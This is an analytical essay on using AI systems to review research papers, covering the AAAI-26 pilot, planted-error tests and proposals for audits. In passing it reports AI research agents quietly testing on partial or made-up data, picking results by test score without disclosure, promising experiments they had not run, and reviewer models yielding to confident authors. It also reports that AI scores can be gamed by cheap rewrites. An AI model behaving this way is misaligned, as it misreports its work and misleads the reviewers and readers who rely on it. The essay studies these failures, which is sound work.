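AI reviewers could also enforce norms that tired or hurried people neglect. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, AI reviews asked for missing comparisons more often than human reviews did. If authors expect reviewers to ask for fair comparisons every time, they may start to include them without being asked. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey from AAAI's 2026 trial, in which participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. These included finding technical errors and raising points the participants had not considered. The participants also thought that AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors.

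LLM-REVal provides some direct evidence that revision improved the papers. Human judges compared 22 AI-written papers with their revisions to see whether the problems raised in the AI reviews had become less serious. They set aside 56 problems that no change to the text could fix. They found improvements in 81 of the other 174 (46.6%), so the higher scores were at least partly deserved. But a reviewer could do the most for the science on the 56 problems that rewriting couldn't fix.

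Enforcing a norm can also teach authors to fake compliance. You et al. cite a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a checklist of good research practices. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. A reviewer that reruns a comparison is harder to fool than one that relies on the authors' word that it was fair. You et al. therefore want AI to check the evidence behind papers and leave a record that others can inspect, instead of predicting what score a human would give.

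In their model, such checks increase the share of papers that reviewers verify, which reduces the benefit of polish. Kuhle reaches a similar conclusion from a model of readers with limited time. If AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to check, readers ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones without checking. If AI reduces the work of checking faster than the work of writing, readers check more papers from both groups.

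Better training data might improve the reporting of failures. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data made its predictions more accurate. An AI reviewer trained on failed experiments might be better at recognizing results that are too good to be true, though Lee notes that nobody has tested this yet.

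## Whether AI critique can replace human scrutiny

If AI reviewers can enforce some norms better than tired people do, a conference could reasonably ask why it still needs human reviewers. The argument for replacing them goes like this:

1. Human review is noisy, and there are too few reviewers.
2. AI reviewers' criticisms are often as good as human ones.
3. AI review is cheap.
4. Therefore, AI reviewers should take over.

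The first premise is largely true. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. Jessica Hullman writes in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that TMLR, a machine learning journal, used to get about 500 submissions every 60 days and now gets that many every 19. She adds that noisy reviewing makes the surge worse, because researchers have more reason to submit sloppy papers if they might get lucky.

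These problems alone are not a reason to prefer AI reviewers. Human committees disagree on about a quarter of papers, but the AI Scientist's newer reviewer matched ICLR's decisions only about as well as a second human committee would have. There are also other ways to address the shortage of reviewers, such as TMLR's planned limit on submissions per author. Still, because human review is weak, an AI reviewer has a lower standard to meet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

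The study in which 45 scientists rated individual criticisms gives the second premise some support. They rated GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported more often than the best human reviewer's. AAAI has since tried AI reviews on a much larger scale at a real conference.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 main track. The AI review contained no score and accompanied at least two human reviews in the first of two rounds. Senior committee members could use all the reviews to decide which papers advanced to the second round, and those papers' authors could then reply to both the AI and human reviews.

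The AI reviewer examined each paper in five stages: how it framed its problem, how clearly it presented the work, whether the experiments were adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms were correct, and how much the work added to earlier research. It could run code when checking the experiments, mathematics and algorithms, and search the web when comparing the work with earlier research. The reviewer then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating use of its models.

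Biswas and colleagues invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate both AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows eight of these differences, and the ninth was a smaller advantage for AI reviews.

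| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
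| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% thought the AI review had found a problem that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

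In the written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow understanding of the paper's field.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. According to an AI judge, the AAAI system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of those errors, so the system left some correct findings out of the final review.

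### Why satisfaction does not measure accuracy

Many survey respondents liked the AI reviews, but a respondent can only mark a review down for missing an error if they know about the error. Suppose a paper presents a new method for predicting floods, and its authors accidentally tuned the method on the test data. One review contains eight sensible suggestions about figures and comparisons but doesn't mention the tuning. The other contains only the point that the tuning invalidates the results. Authors who don't yet understand their mistake may well rate the first review as more thorough and more useful.

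The same problem affects respondents' judgment that AI reviews were better at identifying technical errors, the criterion on which those reviews had their largest lead. Respondents may not have checked whether each alleged error was real. The planted-error test is better evidence because Biswas and colleagues knew where the errors were. But they did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so the 64% result doesn't establish whether the AI system finds more errors than people do.

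Human reviewers were also at a disadvantage in the survey because they gave scores, so authors could blame them for a rejection. The AI reviewer never recommended rejection. This can't fully explain why the AI reviews were rated as more thorough, since authors whose papers were accepted rated them that way too.

The mix of respondents may also have affected the averages. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, the overall comparison makes the AI reviews look better than they were. Respondents also chose whether to take part. AI reviews received only 2,009 ratings, so at least 91% of them were never rated.

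### Experts judge AI research on their own questions

People who know the subject well are better judges of a review because they can see what it left out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

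The AI reviewers mostly agreed with them. Each agent could send drafts to three outside review tools and to a subagent that received only the finished PDF. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It presumably ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the paper, so this is weak evidence against the worry that models are lenient towards their own work.

The subagent also raised many of the experts' objections. One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model was designed for. It tried six hand-designed statistics based on signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The human expert called this "a huge leap", and the subagent objected that these failures did not rule out other signals.

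But the AI reviews listed these serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When a review criticized the basis of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents also cited the most lenient outside tool's favourable verdict on early drafts, even though the other reviewers disagreed. Human readers could also misjudge which criticisms matter most, because an area chair who receives twenty criticisms, one of them fatal, still has to work out which one it is.

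The two rejections are better evidence about AI authors than about AI reviewers, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The rejections do suggest that an in-loop reviewer can identify the right problems without improving the research.

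### From cheap criticism to replacement

The third premise is true of producing a review, but reading and checking one takes much more work. Having three people spend ten minutes each on every AI review at AAAI would take about 11,500 hours. Staff also inspected the early output for 30% of the papers before letting the system continue. Since AAAI kept all of its human reviewers, the pilot did not test how much work AI could save.

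Even if all three premises were true, AI critique could replace human scrutiny only if AI could do all four jobs of peer review: catching errors, judging importance, advising authors and making someone accountable. AI reviewers are strongest at advising authors, who can ignore bad suggestions and get each additional good one for less than a dollar. They can also catch many errors, but a conference that relied on them alone could let through errors that similar models all miss.

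The evidence that AI can replace human scrutiny is weakest for judgments of importance. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human panels were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, while GPT-4o was not. The comparison favours the panels, because people also supplied the novelty ratings, and GPT-4o is an old model. But the result fits the main complaint at AAAI. A wrong judgment about importance is also harder to correct than a wrong claim about an equation, because usually no calculation can settle it.

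Greater accuracy would not make an AI reviewer answerable for its reviews, because it has no reputation to lose. An area chair can question it as they would a human reviewer, but models often give way to a confident reply, as ReviewerToo's did when an author agent promised experiments it had not run.

Having a person sign each AI review might help, but only if that person has time to check it. Otherwise, the signer can be blamed for an assessment that no person made. A more realistic option is to make the conference organizers answerable for the whole system. They would publish how often the AI reviewer misses serious errors or reports errors that don't exist, and withdraw it if those rates were too high. They would need to measure the rates without relying on the same AI reviewer's judgment.

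### Giving reviewers the code and logs

Giving the reviewer evidence that the paper's author did not select makes a check more independent. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that two AI research systems both sometimes tested a method on only part of the data, or on data they had made up. The systems did not mention this in their papers, so a reader could not see the problem.

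In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the AI Scientist v2 chooses which of several candidate studies to report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data, and keep separate test data for the final measurement. Choosing a method by its test result makes the method look better than it is. When Luo's team swapped the test results so that the worst of five candidates appeared to have the best result, the system chose that candidate in 49% of trials. It had never done so with the original results. The final paper would describe only the chosen candidate, so a reviewer would need the logs to see how the system chose it.

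Luo and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, it assessed 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw. The table shows how often it was right.

| Flaw | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of performance measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
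| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless for detecting these flaws. Liu and colleagues cite slightly higher figures, 53.7% and 81.5%, from a 2026 journal version of the study.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic rejection. With the logs and code, the model detected 78% of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had one of these flaws, the model would flag 78 flawed papers and 270 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would be flawed. The flagged papers would need a further check, and the model would miss the other 22 flawed papers.

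A newer model would probably do better, but the test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The prompt named the flaw to look for and explained how to recognize it. For the less common flaws, Luo and colleagues altered existing projects and changed the logs to match, so the logs always contained evidence of the flaw. An author who wanted to deceive a conference could edit the logs to hide such evidence. Conferences could make this harder by having the agent run on a computer that the author does not control.

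Access to logs and code doesn't change how a model reasons, so two models that misunderstand the same statistical test could both approve code that misuses it.

### Machine-checked proofs and planted errors

A machine-checked proof is a more independent test because the program that checks it is not a language model. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean verifies that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how confidently the author writes or on whether the author and the AI reviewer have the same training.

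A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, a paper might claim that a training method always converges, while its formal version assumes a condition that no real network meets. The proof would pass, but the theorem would not apply to any real network. Someone would have to compare the two statements, although that is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Most papers rely on experiments, and a proof assistant can verify little or nothing in them.

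A conference could test its AI reviewer each year by mixing papers with planted errors into its real submissions and counting how many of the errors the reviewer finds. This would show whether a new model or prompt had made the reviewer worse. Biswas and colleagues designed their test so that other conferences can repeat it with their own papers. But organizers can only plant errors they have thought of, so this method may never reveal a blind spot they share with the AI reviewer.

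### Random audits by people

Random audits can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The organizers draw a few accepted papers at random, and experts examine them closely, with the code and data but without seeing the AI review. Suppose that 10% of accepted papers are unsound and that the auditors recognize every unsound paper they check. If they check 50 papers, then

*chance of finding no unsound papers = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%*

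If 10% of the papers an AI reviewer accepted were unsound, auditing 50 of them at random would almost certainly uncover at least one. The number of audits needed hardly depends on the size of the conference, so 50 would be about as informative for 5,000 accepted papers as for 500. If the auditors recognized only half of the unsound papers, the chance of finding none would rise to 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

Fifty audits can reveal a serious problem but can't measure it precisely. If the auditors found five unsound papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Fifty audits would also miss nearly all the other unsound papers, and are probably too few to deter careless authors. In the example from Liu and colleagues' model, changing authors' behaviour required careful reviews of more than 75% of submissions. The organizers would also need to audit some rejected papers, because an AI reviewer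 could reject the most original work and still accept only sound papers.

A conference could compare AI review with human review directly by randomly assigning some submissions to AI reviewers alone and auditing the papers accepted by each route. If 10% of the papers accepted after human review and 15% of those accepted after AI review were unsound, the organizers would need to audit almost 700 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

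The 2026 NeurIPS trial can show whether AI helps human reviewers, and the 2026 EMNLP trial can show whether AI reviews give authors useful extra advice. Both trials keep human reviewers, so neither can show what would happen without them.

### Complement, automate or stop

Biswas and colleagues want AI reviewers to work alongside human ones, and argue that the survey shows the two have complementary strengths. But adding AI reviews while keeping the human ones does not relieve the shortage of reviewers. Some respondents also feared that people who relied on AI would gradually become worse at reviewing, in which case human reviewers would contribute less.

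Hullman also opposes a ban, but she distinguishes between two kinds of automated check. Some look for basic failures such as plagiarism, fake citations or missing code. Others use signs such as statistical significance or preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) to judge whether the science is good. She considers the second kind much more contentious, because authors will produce whatever signs the checks reward and may neglect theory or exploratory work. She wants developers to state how they assume each sign relates to scientific quality, so that researchers can debate those assumptions before a conference adopts the check.

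Other researchers, including You and colleagues, would automate more of the checking. Liu and colleagues propose a system in which authors list their main claims and how to test them, and anyone can earn a reward for reproducing a result or finding a decisive counterexample. They warn that this could favour minor, easily tested claims over difficult, important questions. They also propose that a conference accept a study for publication before its results are known. AI agents would check that the authors had followed their plan, while people would judge whether the question was worth asking. These proposals still leave judgments about importance to people.

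Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say an AI reviewing system must at least preserve the variety of expert opinion and not be trivially easy to game, and they conclude from their experiments that current systems fail both conditions. Before automating review, they say, researchers would also have to settle who is accountable for mistakes and how to check that automation improves decisions. They cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. At AAAI, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future. These results are compatible, because someone can find an AI review useful without wanting it to be official.

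Hullman argues against waiting for checks that nobody can game, because any automated rule that directs reviewers' attention can be gamed to some extent. This is a good objection to demanding a perfect system, but Baumann and colleagues ask only that gaming not be trivial. AI scoring fails even that weaker test, since a rewrite that costs $0.25 adds almost half a point to a paper's score. Their evidence is stronger against AI reviewers whose scores decide which papers a conference accepts than against AI reviews that go to authors as advice, without a score.
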